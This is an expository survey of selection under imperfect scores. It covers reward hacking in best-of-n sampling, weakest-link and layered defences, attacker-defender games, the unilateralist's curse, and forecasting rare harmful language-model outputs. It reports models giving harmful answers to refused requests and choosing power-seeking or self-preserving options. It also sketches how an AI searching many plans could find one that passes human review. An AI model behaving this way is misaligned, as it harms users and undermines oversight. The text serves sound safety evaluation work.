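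The theorem requires that a larger $n$ shift probability steadily towards higher scores. Specifically, the ratio of the density for a larger $n$ to the density for a smaller one must increase with the score, and so must the derivative of the log density with respect to $n$. Best-of-n sampling meets both conditions, because the ratio is proportional to a positive power of $u$ and the derivative is $1/n+\ln u$, both of which increase with $u$. The true reward must also be bounded and never negative.

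Khalaf and colleagues distinguish four cases. Simple formulas for the true reward at each score percentile $u$ can produce all four, because the average of $u^k$ for the chosen answer is $n/(n+k)$.

| Case | True reward at percentile u | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 10 | n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady improvement | $u$ | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Reward hacking: a rise, then a fall | $u-u^4$ | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.03 |
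| Reward grokking: a fall, then a rise | $1-u+u^4$ | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| Immediate decline | $1-u$ | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

Khalaf and colleagues state the theorem for any bounded true reward, which is too broad. If the true reward is $u-u^4+0.4u^{20}$, where $u$ is the score percentile, its average rises to 0.374 at three answers, falls to 0.319 at eighteen and then climbs towards 0.4, so it changes direction twice. For best-of-n sampling, the conclusion holds if the true reward changes direction at most once as $u$ rises. Such a reward crosses any fixed level at most twice, and its average with weights $nu^{n-1}$ crosses that level no more often as $n$ changes.

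This matters to a developer who tries increasing values of $n$ and stops when the results get worse. If the curve can have only one peak, stopping there is right, apart from sampling error. But if the reward model is misleading about good answers and reliable about the very best, the results could get worse and then improve again, and the developer could stop too soon.

Their first experiment used 60,000 answers by a small language model to one summarising task, with a reward model's scores as the proxy. The researchers set the true reward equal to the score for most answers, but among the top-scoring answers they made it fall as the score rose. The true reward of the chosen answer rose and then fell as $n$ increased, which the construction more or less guarantees. The second experiment was closer to practice. One established reward model stood in for human judgement, and the researchers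 trained much smaller ones on between 10,000 and 80,000 of its choices, in some cases after reversing a quarter of them at random. They then applied each small model to 800 prompts with 12,600 answers each. Over-selection appeared in some of these runs, and in others the small model was so poor that any selection did harm.

One of their remedies, soft best-of-n sampling, makes the choice less extreme. The system draws $n$ answers and picks answer $i$ with a probability proportional to $e^{\lambda r_i}$, where $r_i$ is its score. If $\lambda$ is 0, every answer is equally likely, and as $\lambda$ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-n sampling. In the first experiment, when the score was wrong about only the top 5% of answers, the best $\lambda$ gave a true reward about 10% higher than ordinary best-of-n once $n$ reached about 50. To find the best $\lambda$ or $n$ with their method,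 a developer needs true ratings for a sample of answers. These are needed only once, so they can come from a slower and more expensive judge.

### Whether best-of-n sampling is the best method

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that best-of-n sampling is generally suboptimal. Sriraman and Block (2026) prove in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* that it is optimal if the developer chooses $n$ well. These results are compatible because the two papers measure success and the reward model's errors differently.

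| | Huang and colleagues | Sriraman and Block |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Average true reward of the chosen answer | Chance that the chosen answer is truly better than a fresh one |
| Error of the reward model | Average squared difference between score and true reward | Share of answer pairs that it puts in the wrong order |
| Best-of-n with a well-chosen n | Optimal only under a strict condition | Optimal |
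| Best-of-n with a very large n | Can get worse | Can get worse |

Huang and colleagues compare the chosen answer with the output of an ideal model. How close a method can come depends on coverage, which measures how often the original model already produces the ideal model's answers. If the ideal model gives only the best 1% of the original model's answers, each of them is 100 times as likely as before, and the coverage number $C$ is 100. With an average squared error of $\varepsilon^2$, every method that relies on the same samples and scores can fall short of the ideal by at least

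$$\tfrac14\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

If $\varepsilon^2$ is one in 10,000, this is 0.025 for the best 1% of answers and 0.25 for the best 0.01%, on a scale from 0 to 1. Rare answers are hard to select reliably because the reward model can be badly wrong about them and still have a small average error.

Best-of-n sampling can match this limit if no answer is much more likely under the ideal model than under the original one. If some answers are, and only the average ratio of the two probabilities is small, it can fall short of the limit. Huang and colleagues therefore propose a more complicated procedure that avoids relying too heavily on answers the original model rarely gives. They prove that it reaches the limit and that its performance does not get worse as $n$ grows. When they tried both methods on school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-n sampling rose and then fell as $n$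 grew, while the accuracy of their procedure rose and did not fall back.

Sriraman and Block object to that paper's measure of error. Doubling all the scores would change the squared error but none of the choices. Developers also train most reward models on comparisons between pairs of answers, so the size of a score may have no clear meaning. If success is measured by win rate (the chance of beating a fresh answer, with ties counting half), best-of-n sampling with a well-chosen $n$ does as well as any method can guarantee. By this measure, the more complicated procedure can do arbitrarily worse. They add that in Huang and colleagues' own experiments, well-tuned best-of-n sampling mostly did better than that procedure.

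The two measures agree when every answer is either right or wrong, and Huang and colleagues had already found tuned best-of-n sampling optimal in that case. They can disagree when answers vary in quality. Suppose the original model's answers are all worth 50 points, and a selection method returns an answer worth 51 points in 95% of cases and an answer worth nothing in the other 5%. Its win rate is 95%, but its average is 48.5 points, which is worse than no selection.

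Win rate is a sensible measure for a company whose customers compare drafts of an email, because a bad draft does little more harm than a mediocre one. For medical advice, where one terrible answer can outweigh many small improvements, the average true reward is a better measure, and the developer should be more cautious about how many answers to draw. Sriraman and Block also propose a variant that limits the choice of rare answers and does not get worse at large $n$, but their guarantee covers its win rate, so it does not rule out an occasional disastrous answer.

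## When an opponent or the least cautious person chooses

A company that picks an AI model's answer by an imperfect score still wants a good answer, but a burglar picking a window wants the weakest one, so extra windows can only help the burglar. A group can suffer in a similar way without any hostility if any one member can act for everyone, because the member who is most optimistic about the result then makes the decision.

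### Three ways to meet the worst draw

Suppose a building has ten entry points whose strengths are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 100. Each entry point has an average strength of 50, but the weakest of the ten averages 100/11, or about 9.

An intruder who tries one of the ten entry points at random meets an average strength of 50 and picks the weakest one time in ten. A burglar who has studied the building chooses the weakest, which has an average strength of 9. If the ten are sections of a flood wall instead, the wall's strength also averages 9, even though nobody seeks out the weakest section, because every section has to hold.

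These cases call for different repairs. Adding 10 points of strength to any entry point raises the average strength a random intruder meets by 1 point. Against the flood or the burglar, the same work usually achieves nothing unless it goes to the weakest point. Even repairing that point completely raises the minimum only to about 18, the average strength of the second weakest. Doubling the number of entry points leaves the average for a random intruder at 50 but lowers the minimum to about 5.

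Unlike a flood, a burglar can adapt when somebody strengthens the defences. The burglar may wait for the guard to leave, look for an entrance that is missing from the plans, or give up and rob someone else.

### Total effort, weakest link and best shot

Protection often depends on the work of several people, each of whom would rather leave it to the others. Economists had usually assumed that only the sum of their contributions matters. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, added two other cases. Under the weakest-link rule the smallest contribution determines the result, and under the best-shot rule the largest does.

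Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applies the three cases to computer systems and illustrates them with a city's defences. A wall's strength may depend on its builders' total work or on the height of its lowest point. If the city has several walls, only the highest may matter.

In Varian's model, person $i$ makes an effort $x_i$ at a cost of $c_i$ per unit and gains $v_i$ if the system works. The expected payoff is

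$$v_i\,P(F(x_1,x_2)) - c_i x_i,$$

where $F$ is the sum, minimum or maximum of the two efforts and $P$ is the resulting probability that the system works. For a numerical example, let $P(x) = 1-e^{-x}$, let effort cost 1 per unit, and let a working system be worth 20 to Dora and 10 to Emil. Someone who works alone stops when another unit of effort no longer pays, which gives a reliability of $1-c/v$. That is 95% for Dora, after 3.0 units of effort, and 90% for Emil, after 2.3. The table compares the Nash equilibria with the efforts that would be best for the two together.

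| What counts | Nash equilibrium | Best for both together |
|---|---|---|
| Total effort | Dora does 3.0, Emil nothing: 95% | 3.4 in total: 97% |
| Weakest link | Equal efforts of up to 2.3 each: at most 90% | 2.7 each: 93% |
| Best shot | Either Dora does 3.0 or Emil does 2.3: 95% or 90% | 3.4 by one person: 97% |

When total effort counts, the person with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work and the other free rides. Varian concludes that the same person does the work in the best-shot case, but the example has a second equilibrium, in which Emil does the work and Dora free rides. If Emil puts in 2.3 units of effort, Dora gets a payoff of 18 by doing nothing and only 16 by doing the job better herself.

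Under the weakest-link rule, people don't benefit from free riding, because a person who does less than the other lowers the result for both. But if each expects the other to do nothing, neither has a reason to start. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) tested these incentives in experiments where participants contributed one after another. As the theory predicts, free riding was least common under the weakest-link rule and most common under the best-shot rule.

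Adding people makes a system more reliable if reliability depends on their total effort, and less reliable if it depends on the weakest link, the person who makes the least effort. Suppose everyone gains 1 from a working system and each person's cost per unit of effort is drawn uniformly between 0 and 0.2. One person achieves an average reliability of 90%. With ten people, the average rises to 98% in the total-effort case, where the person with the lowest cost determines the outcome. In the weakest-link case, the person with the highest cost determines it, and the average falls to 82% even in the best equilibrium. A manager of a weakest-link system may therefore gain more by helping or replacing its least motivated member than by recruiting.

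The right legal rule also depends on whether total effort or the weakest link determines the outcome. Varian shows that when total effort counts, a fine equal to the other people's losses gives the right incentive if it is paid by the person who can prevent failures most cheaply. This fails for a weakest link, where everyone must make an effort, because someone who is fully compensated for a failure has no reason to prevent it and so becomes the weak link. A court should instead set a standard of care, 2.7 units each in the example, and make only those who fall short of it pay.

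In many real systems, a strong part makes up for some of a weak part's failings. Cornes (2007) finds that these "weaker-link" cases have a single equilibrium, whereas weakest-link cases can have many, depending on what people expect of each other.

### Layers of defence

An attacker facing ten entry points side by side needs to get through only one, so the defense is only as strong as its weakest barrier. If the same ten barriers stand one behind another, the attacker has to get through them all, so the strongest barrier determines the strength of the defense. The strongest averages 91, compared with 9 for the weakest.

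Layers also help when each sometimes fails. If three independent layers each stop 90% of attacks, only $0.1^3$, or 0.1%, get through. If all three fail against the same attacks, 10% get through, as with a single layer. Even a small shared weakness lets many more attacks through. Suppose 1% of attacks exploit a flaw that all three layers share, and each layer independently misses about 9.1% of the rest, so that its overall failure rate is still 10%. About 1.1% of attacks then get through, about eleven times as many as with fully independent layers.

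These percentages describe a fixed mixture of attacks. An attacker who learns about the shared flaw will use it every time and always succeed. She can also gain by learning which layer stopped her. She needs 1,000 attempts on average if each attempt must pass all three independent layers afresh, but only 10 per layer, or 30 in total, if she can keep her progress and work on one layer at a time. A defender should therefore look for layers that fail for different reasons, and avoid revealing which one blocked an attack.

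### Why it matters who moves second

An attacker often sees the defence before choosing where to strike. Suppose guards can watch one of two gates. We score each outcome by how much of the city's treasure they save, so the attacker wants a low score.

| | Attacker goes north | Attacker goes south |
|---|---|---|
| Guards go north | 10 | 2 |
| Guards go south | 4 | 8 |

If the guards move first and the attacker sees them, the guards save 2 by going north or 4 by going south, so they go south. If the attacker has to commit first, the guards save 10 if the attacker goes north or 8 if the attacker goes south, so the attacker goes south and the guards save 8.

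Moving second is never a disadvantage in a game of this kind, where one side's gain is the other's loss. If $a_{ij}$ is the defender's payoff from defence $i$ against attack $j$, then

$$\max_i\min_j a_{ij} \;\le\; \min_j\max_i a_{ij}.$$

The left side is what the defender can secure by moving first, and the right side is what she can secure by moving second. The inequality holds because the smallest number in any row is at most the number where that row crosses any given column, which is at most the largest number in that column. This includes the row with the highest minimum and the column with the lowest maximum.

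The guards can do better by choosing at random and keeping their choice secret. If they go north with probability one third, they save 6 on average whichever gate the attacker picks. The attacker can hold them to that average by tossing a fair coin to pick a gate, so when both sides choose secretly and at random, a single value of 6 replaces the gap between 4 and 8.

When interests partly coincide, moving first can be an advantage. Suppose a system's reliability depends on total effort, and Dora can announce before Emil acts that she will do nothing. Emil then contributes 2.3 units of effort. Dora's payoff rises from 16 to 18, but the system's reliability falls from 95% to 90%. Varian therefore recommends that the person with less to gain move first.

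### What limits an attacker

An informed burglar is sure to find the weakest of ten entry points only if inspecting them takes no effort. Suppose each inspection takes as much effort as overcoming 4 points of strength. By Weitzman's search rule, she should break in at the first entry point weaker than about 28. She then inspects 3.4 entry points on average, and the one she chooses has an average strength of about 15. If each inspection takes as much effort as 8 points, she stops at the first entry point below 40, and the average strength rises to about 20. Making a building harder to inspect therefore protects it even if its entry points are no stronger.

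The attacker's estimates can also be wrong. Suppose the ten strengths are normally distributed with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 15, and her errors have the same standard deviation. The weakest entry point has an average strength of 27, but the one that looks weakest to her has an average strength of 34. Her estimate for that one averages 17, so the optimizer's curse affects her too.

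Varian considers an attacker who can vary the size of the attack. In his model, the attacker gives up if the defender has the lower ratio of cost to benefit, and the defender then makes just enough effort to deter an attack. The model is too simple because it covers only small changes in effort, and a defence that makes a small attack unprofitable may still leave a large one profitable. Suppose the system works with probability $1-e^{-z}$, where $z$ is the defender's effort minus the attacker's, and effort costs each side 1 per unit. A defender who gains 100 from a working system will make an effort of 4.6 when nobody attacks, for a reliability of 99%. An attacker who gains 50 from a failure would lose money on one unit of attack, which raises the chance of failure only from 1% to 2.7%. But four units raise it to 55%, which is worth about 27 to the attacker and costs 4.

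### The unilateralist's curse

A group can get a bad result even if all its members want the same thing. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine that any of twenty countries could cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles into the atmosphere. Nineteen decide the risks are too great, but one disagrees and goes ahead. In their real example, many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia in the nineteenth century. In 1859 the landowner Thomas Austin did, expecting little harm, and the rabbits destroyed large areas of farmland.

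In their model, an act has the same true value $V$ for the common good whoever performs it. Each of $N$ people estimates $V$ with an independent error and acts if the estimate is positive. If the errors have distribution function $F$, a person refrains from a harmful act with probability $F(-V)$, so at least one person acts with probability

$$1-F(-V)^N.$$

For an act worth −1 and standard normal errors, $F(1)$ is 84%, so one person would act 16% of the time. At least one person would act 58% of the time in a group of five, and 97% of the time in a group of twenty. No one is selfish or biased, and the average of the estimates becomes more accurate as people join, but the decision depends on the highest estimate, which moves further above the truth.

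The effect is smaller when people share errors. If the five errors have a correlation of 0.5, at least one person acts 41% of the time instead of 58%.

The curse can also block good acts. If an act worth +1 needs the consent of all five people, at least one mistakenly refuses 58% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that some vetoes in the United Nations Security Council, where any of five permanent members can block a resolution, may come from such errors as well as from national interests.

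### Remedies

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should become just enough less willing to act alone to cancel the group's bias. They describe three ways to do this.

People can share their information and reasoning before anyone acts. This may be impossible if they don't know who else could act, or if the information is itself dangerous.

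They can also correct their own estimates, as a careful bidder does at an auction. Each person's decision matters only if everyone else has decided not to act, so each should ask what the act would be worth in that case. If true values are standard normal, each person should act only on an estimate above 0.54 in a group of two, or above 1 in a group of four. The same calculation gives about 1.13 for five.

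Finally, they can keep their opinions but let the group decide. They might follow an existing law, hold a vote, or imagine how a vote would go. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA (genetic material combined from different sources) until they had discussed its safety. The pause lasted until the following February, when scientists at a conference at Asilomar agreed on guidelines.

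The next table compares these methods for five people with independent standard normal errors.

| Rule | Chance of an act worth −1 | Chance of an act worth +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone with a positive estimate acts | 58% | Nearly 100% |
| One person, picked arbitrarily, decides | 16% | 84% |
| Each acts only on an estimate above 1.13 | 8% | 95% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 97% |
| The group acts if the average estimate is positive | 1% | 99% |

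Voting works well here, but the group has to decide who may vote. Bostrom and colleagues point out that limiting the vote to those able to act leaves out millions of people the act may affect. It also leaves out anyone who disliked the idea so much that they never developed the ability. A country that intends to go ahead whatever the result perhaps shouldn't have a vote.

Checking for mistakes helps even without a vote. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, an essay about campaigning for AI systems that may deserve moral consideration, gives the example of ten organisations that each have a 10% chance of mistaking a harmful campaign for a good one. The chance that none of them launches it is only 35%. If outside criticism and internal checks cut the error rate to 3%, this rises to 74%. It also rises to 74% if the error rate stays at 10% but the campaign needs the support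 of any two of the ten organisations.

### How serious the curse is

*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on LessWrong, objects that sensible people would not act on their own impressions. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* considers a group deciding whether to publish a risky paper that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each person's impression is right with probability $p$. If the others publish whenever their impression is favourable, their silence means that all $n-1$ of them had an unfavourable one. Someone with a favourable impression should then believe that publishing is good with a probability of only

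$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{n-2}}.$$

With five people who are right 75% of the time, this probability is 3.6%, so the person should stay silent. But if everyone always stayed silent for this reason, nobody could learn anything from the others' silence, and each person should trust a favourable impression again. In the post's equilibrium, people with a favourable impression publish only some of the time, at random.

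For fifteen such people, that is about 15% of the time. At least one of them then publishes a bad paper in 43% of cases, compared with 99% if they all follow their impressions. This supports the objection, but they still fail to publish a good paper 18% of the time. A majority vote would be wrong in less than 2% of cases, so coordinating would still help them a lot.

Real people seem to be less careful than this. Lewis, Allen and colleagues (2024), in *It Only Takes One*, ran eight experiments, some with elected policymakers, doctors, judges and AI researchers. Participants often went ahead when their own information only slightly favoured the act, even though others might have known more. They also disliked being solely responsible for a bad result, which made them more cautious. This caution was usually too weak to offset their readiness to act, but it reduced mistaken acts when only a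 few people could act and they knew the stakes were high.

Another objection is that people have done great good by defying those around them. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, also a LessWrong post, cites Harriet Tubman, who helped people escape from slavery, and Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Nazis. It argues that fear of punishment, loyalty and the habit of deferring to others already discourage independent action, and that another general reason to conform would slow progress further.

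Bostrom and colleagues concede that following their principle might not have improved history on the whole, but they reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that the curse could have done good in the past by offsetting too much deference. Some of the examples also fall outside the model, which assumes that everyone has the same goal. Slaveholders and Tubman had different goals, so their disagreement did not come from random errors in estimating the common good.

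Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks institutions often deal with the problem already. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials are meant to catch the dangers. Entrepreneurs who back ideas that most people consider worthless will usually fail, but society gains from the few who are right. Armstrong expects the curse to matter most for rare disasters, badly regulated activities and new technologies, where such protection is missing. His example of all three is future AI. It is therefore useful to ask whether anyone can stop or reverse a mistaken act before it does serious harm.

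### Worst-case assumptions in AI alignment

Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems act as people intend, often assume that something will go as badly as possible. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, urges them to think like security engineers. The reasons for assuming the worst vary, and they justify different degrees of pessimism.

The assumption is easiest to defend when an AI system is itself looking for gaps. Suppose one plan in 100,000 is harmful and would still pass human review. A system that picked plans at random would choose such a plan only 0.001% of the time, but a system that wanted to cause harm and could examine a million plans would almost certainly find one.

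Treating a training process as an opponent would exaggerate the risk if the process produces harmful systems only by chance. If most of the systems it could produce have harmful goals, the result will probably be harmful. But if half of them are safe, the developer has a 50% chance of getting a safe one, because training does not select for harmful ones.

Other reasons for assuming the worst don't depend on expecting it to happen. Cryptographers assume that someone intercepts every message, because a code that stays secure under that assumption is also secure when no one does. A researcher who wants a method that works without inspecting the inner workings of an AI model may likewise assume that nobody can inspect them. A project may also have a hundred unlikely ways to fail and need to avoid all of them, so it can make sense for someone to work on each.

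Researchers may also want to prepare for the situations where their effort would most improve the chance of success. If that chance, $p$, follows an S-shaped logistic curve as alignment research advances, the slope of the curve is proportional to $p(1-p)$, which is about 25 times as large at 50% as at 1% or 99%. Someone who thinks disaster unlikely should therefore prepare for a world that is worse than expected, while someone who thinks it nearly certain should prepare for one that is better than expected.

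Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher who wrote his doctoral thesis on worst-case assumptions, replied that most such assumptions make the alignment problem impossible to solve. A program that learns from examples needs some connection between those examples and later cases. If an opponent can change that connection at will, no method can guarantee good predictions. Steinhardt thought the techniques then available could not make language models fully robust against adversaries, but he expected researchers to learn from trying. He was more hopeful that assumptions based on observing real systems would continue to hold, even for AGI.

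One answer to Steinhardt is to seek a weaker guarantee. Nobody can promise accurate forecasts in every possible world, but a forecaster who combines the advice of several experts can do nearly as well over time as the best of them, whatever happens. If even the best expert forecasts badly, the forecaster may too.

Choosing the option with the best worst case can also be a poor decision. Suppose one safety method scores 90 in 99 of 100 situations and 0 in the last, while a second method always scores 1. The second has the better worst case, but the first averages about 89. If an opponent can bring about that last situation, the second method is better, though a score of 1 may still be useless. If the situation arises by chance, the first method is far better unless that one failure would be catastrophic.

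Engineers who run large computer services often use a standard between the average and the worst case, such as the response time that 99% of requests meet. This works for ordinary traffic, but an attacker who can choose the requests will send only the kinds that fall in the slowest 1%.

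## The worst behaviour of an AI model over very many uses

If 99% of requests meet a response-time standard, 10,000 in every million still miss it. A company can tolerate slow responses, but even one response in which an AI model explains how to make a poison may be too many. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, contrast typical safety tests of hundreds to thousands of queries with the billions that people send to deployed models every day. A developer therefore has to use a small sample to judge the worst of an enormous number of draws.

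### What a clean test can rule out

Suppose a model passes 1,000 independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of such a clean test is $(1-p)^{1000}$. This chance falls to 5% when

$$p = 1-0.05^{1/1000} \approx 0.3\%.$$

A tester who sees no failures in 1,000 trials can rule out only rates above about 0.3% at 95% confidence, and a rate of 0.3% would mean 3,000 failures in a million uses. For $n$ trials without a failure, the limit is about $3/n$, because $\ln 20$ is close to 3. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure.

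A failure rate of one per million uses may still be too high for a popular model. A million uses have a 63% chance of including at least one failure, and a billion uses will include about a thousand.

A tester may also want to know the chance that the next $N$ uses will all be clean. If every failure rate between 0 and 100% seemed equally likely before the test, this chance is $(m+1)/(m+N+1)$ after $m$ clean trials. After 1,000 clean trials, it is 50% for the next thousand uses, 9% for the next ten thousand and 0.1% for the next million. Most developers have reason to expect a low failure rate before they test. Including that expectation in the calculation would raise these chances, but the result would then depend partly on it.

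The query that most often produces a failure is very likely to be missing from the test. If 1,000 test queries and a million queries after release come from the same source, each of the 1,001,000 is equally likely to be that query, so the chance that it arrives after release is 99.9%.

### Measuring how risky each query is

A tester can learn more from 1,000 queries by measuring how likely each one is to cause a failure. The same query may produce a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. Jones and colleagues call the probability that a query produces a specified behaviour the query's elicitation probability. A tester can estimate it by drawing many answers to the same query. If the behaviour is one exact answer, the tester can calculate the probability with much less computation by multiplying the probabilities that the model gives to each successive word.

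If $p_i$ is the elicitation probability of query $i$, three quantities describe the risk from $n$ queries:

- The worst-query risk is the largest of the $p_i$.
- The behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose $p_i$ exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 50%.
- The aggregate risk is the chance that at least one answer shows the behaviour when the model answers each query once, which is $1-(1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_n)$.

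These can differ greatly, as three imaginary sets of 100,000 queries show.

| Elicitation probabilities | Worst-query risk | Behaviour frequency, threshold 50% | Aggregate risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% for every query | 0.001% | 0 | 63% |
| 1% for a hundred queries, 0 for the rest | 1% | 0 | 63% |
| 90% for one query, 0 for the rest | 90% | 1 in 100,000 | 90% |

A developer who blocks the most dangerous queries would remove all the risk in the last case and almost none in the first.

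### Extending a straight line

To forecast the worst-query risk, Jones and colleagues estimate the level that one query in $n$ reaches. When $n$ is larger than the number of test queries, the test set may contain no query that reaches that level, so they have to extrapolate.

Extrapolating the probabilities directly can give impossible results. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one in a hundred has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and the highest has one in 10,000. The level has risen a hundredfold for ten times as many queries. If it kept doing so, it would reach 100% at 100,000 queries and 10,000% at a million. Jones and colleagues therefore convert each probability into a score,

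$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p),$$

which rises with $p$ and has no upper or lower limit. Any forecast score converts back into a probability between 0 and 1. The forecast has four steps:

1. Calculate the scores of all test queries and keep the ten highest.
2. For each of the ten, find the share $S$ of test queries that score at least as high.
3. Fit a straight line, $\ln S = a\psi + b$, to the ten points.
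4. Set $S$ to $1/n$, solve for the score and convert it back into a probability.

The slope $a$ is negative, because fewer queries reach a higher score. Step 4 gives $\psi = -(\ln n + b)/a$. The paper has the opposite sign before $b$, apparently by mistake. In the example, a line through the two known points gives the following forecasts.

| Number of queries | Score that one query reaches | Elicitation probability |
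|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.63 | 0.0001% (observed) |
| 1,000 | −2.22 | 0.01% (observed) |
| 10,000 | −1.81 | 0.2% (forecast) |
| 100,000 | −1.41 | 1.7% (forecast) |
| 1,000,000 | −1.00 | 6.5% (forecast) |

Each tenfold increase in the number of queries adds 0.41 to the score. This multiplies $-\ln p$ by two thirds, so $-\ln p$ follows a power law in that number.

Small changes in the test results can greatly change such a forecast. If the highest probability among the 1,000 queries had been one in 100,000 instead of one in 10,000, the forecast for a million queries would fall from 6.5% to 0.13%. Fitting the line to ten points instead of two makes it steadier, but it still depends on which queries happened to be in the test.

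The straight line is exact if high scores have an exponential tail. Jones and colleagues justify it by the Gumbel limit of extreme value theory, but normally distributed scores lead to the same limit, and their tail falls faster than any exponential. Forecasts from a line fitted to the top of a normal sample would become more exaggerated as $n$ grows. Theory alone can't show that the line stays straight over several orders of magnitude, so the experiments are important.

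### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues first tested the method on four of Anthropic's Claude models, using questions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. An AI model wrote 100,000 questions for each substance. The researchers used between 100 and 1,000 of them to forecast the worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000 others, then compared the forecast with the measured value. Their baseline, which they call the log-normal method, fits a normal distribution to all the test scores.

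| Forecasts of worst-query risk | Straight line through the ten highest scores | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

An error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of about 50, and 2.4 is a factor of about 250. The straight-line forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. If the average error covers the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a typical factor of more than 3,000. These misses matter less than they seem because most of the probabilities were tiny. Both methods had average errors of less than two percentage points. Forecasting one in a billion when the truth is one in a million hardly changes a developer's decision about a single query.

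Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than ones that are too high, since they could persuade a developer to release an unsafe model. Jones and colleagues forecast the level that one query in $n$ exceeds. At least one of $n$ queries exceeds that level 63% of the time, so even a perfect estimate of it would be below the worst query in 63% of cases, rather than in half of them, as they say of an unbiased method. Their forecasts were too low in only 34% of cases, which suggests that the straight line usually puts the level too high. They do report overestimates that grow the further they forecast, as one would expect if the true tail falls somewhat faster than the line.

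The advantage over the baseline was larger in forecasts of behaviour frequency, meaning how many queries would exceed a threshold that few or none of the test queries had reached. The straight-line forecasts were wrong by a factor of six or seven on average, and the log-normal baseline by a factor of 2,000 to 11,000. A moderate underestimate of the highest scores leads to a huge underestimate of how many queries pass a high threshold. For aggregate risk over as many as 500,000 queries, forecasts from 1,000 test queries had an average error of 1.3 powers of ten, compared with 2.5 for the baseline.

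Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact answer, but a model can word the same dangerous information in many ways. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers drew at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries and checked whether the answers contained key information. The forecasts of the worst-query risk were off by an average of 17 percentage points. They correctly predicted whether any query would have an elicitation probability above 50% in 75% of cases.

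Jones and colleagues also looked for rare behaviour in ordinary commercial use, where businesses give a model standing instructions, for example to act as a medical or sales assistant. The researchers generated 100,000 such instructions and measured how often each led the model to choose a power-seeking or self-preserving option in multiple-choice questions. The average forecast error was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the baseline. Developers most need a forecast when no instruction in the test has pushed the probability of such a choice above 50%. In those cases the errors were 14 and 18 points, a modest advantage. A model's choice in a written question may also differ from what it does when it can act.

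The same forecasts can help testers choose between running more queries and running better ones. In one experiment, testers seeking the highest elicitation probability could buy queries from an expensive AI model or 10 to 100 times as many from a cheap one. Choosing by forecast was right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the model that won more often. When the two models' results differed by more than a factor of a hundred, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

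### One answer or ten thousand

A model can look much safer when tested with one answer per query than with thousands. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small models on 313 harmful requests of the kind their developers had trained them to refuse. Each model gave one "greedy" answer to each request, always choosing the most likely next word, and then 10,000 answers with the usual random choice of words. Another AI model judged which answers were harmful.

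| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Part of the difference could come from switching to random word choice, since even one random answer may be riskier than a greedy one. But the share of requests with at least one harmful answer kept rising as the models gave more random answers. Llama-3.1-8B also looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but less safe after about 1,000 answers per request. A safety ranking based on a few answers can therefore be wrong for a model that will answer the same request many times.

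These models are small, and their percentages can't be used to estimate the failure rates of larger ones. All the requests were harmful, so the results also don't show how often ordinary users would receive a harmful answer.

### When the judge makes mistakes

When a request is rated by the worst of its 10,000 answers, one false alarm is enough to mark it as unsafe. If the judge wrongly flags a harmless answer with probability $f$, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 10,000 harmless answers is $1-(1-f)^{10000}$.

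| The judge wrongly flags | Requests with at least one false alarm in 10,000 harmless answers |
|---|---|
| 1 answer in 10,000 | 63% |
| 1 answer in 100,000 | 10% |
| 1 answer in 1,000,000 | 1% |

A judge that correctly labels 99.99% of harmless answers could therefore make a perfectly safe model look unsafe on most requests. One false alarm in about 7,400 answers would be enough to produce the whole 74% for Llama-3.1-8B.

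Rare false alarms can make the count far too high, but even frequent misses may barely lower it. If ten of the 10,000 answers are harmful and the judge misses each with probability one half, it misses all ten less than once in a thousand cases.

Angell and colleagues acknowledge that AI judges make mistakes, but they do not measure how often theirs raises a false alarm. Their table implies that if the false-alarm rate is the same for all five models and all requests, it cannot be much above one in 50,000. A higher rate would have flagged more than the 17.9% of requests that were flagged for Olmo-3-7B. Even at one in 50,000, at least 68% of requests would have a truly harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B. The share could be as low as 11% for Phi-4 and zero for Olmo-3-7B, so false alarms matter most for the models that look safest.

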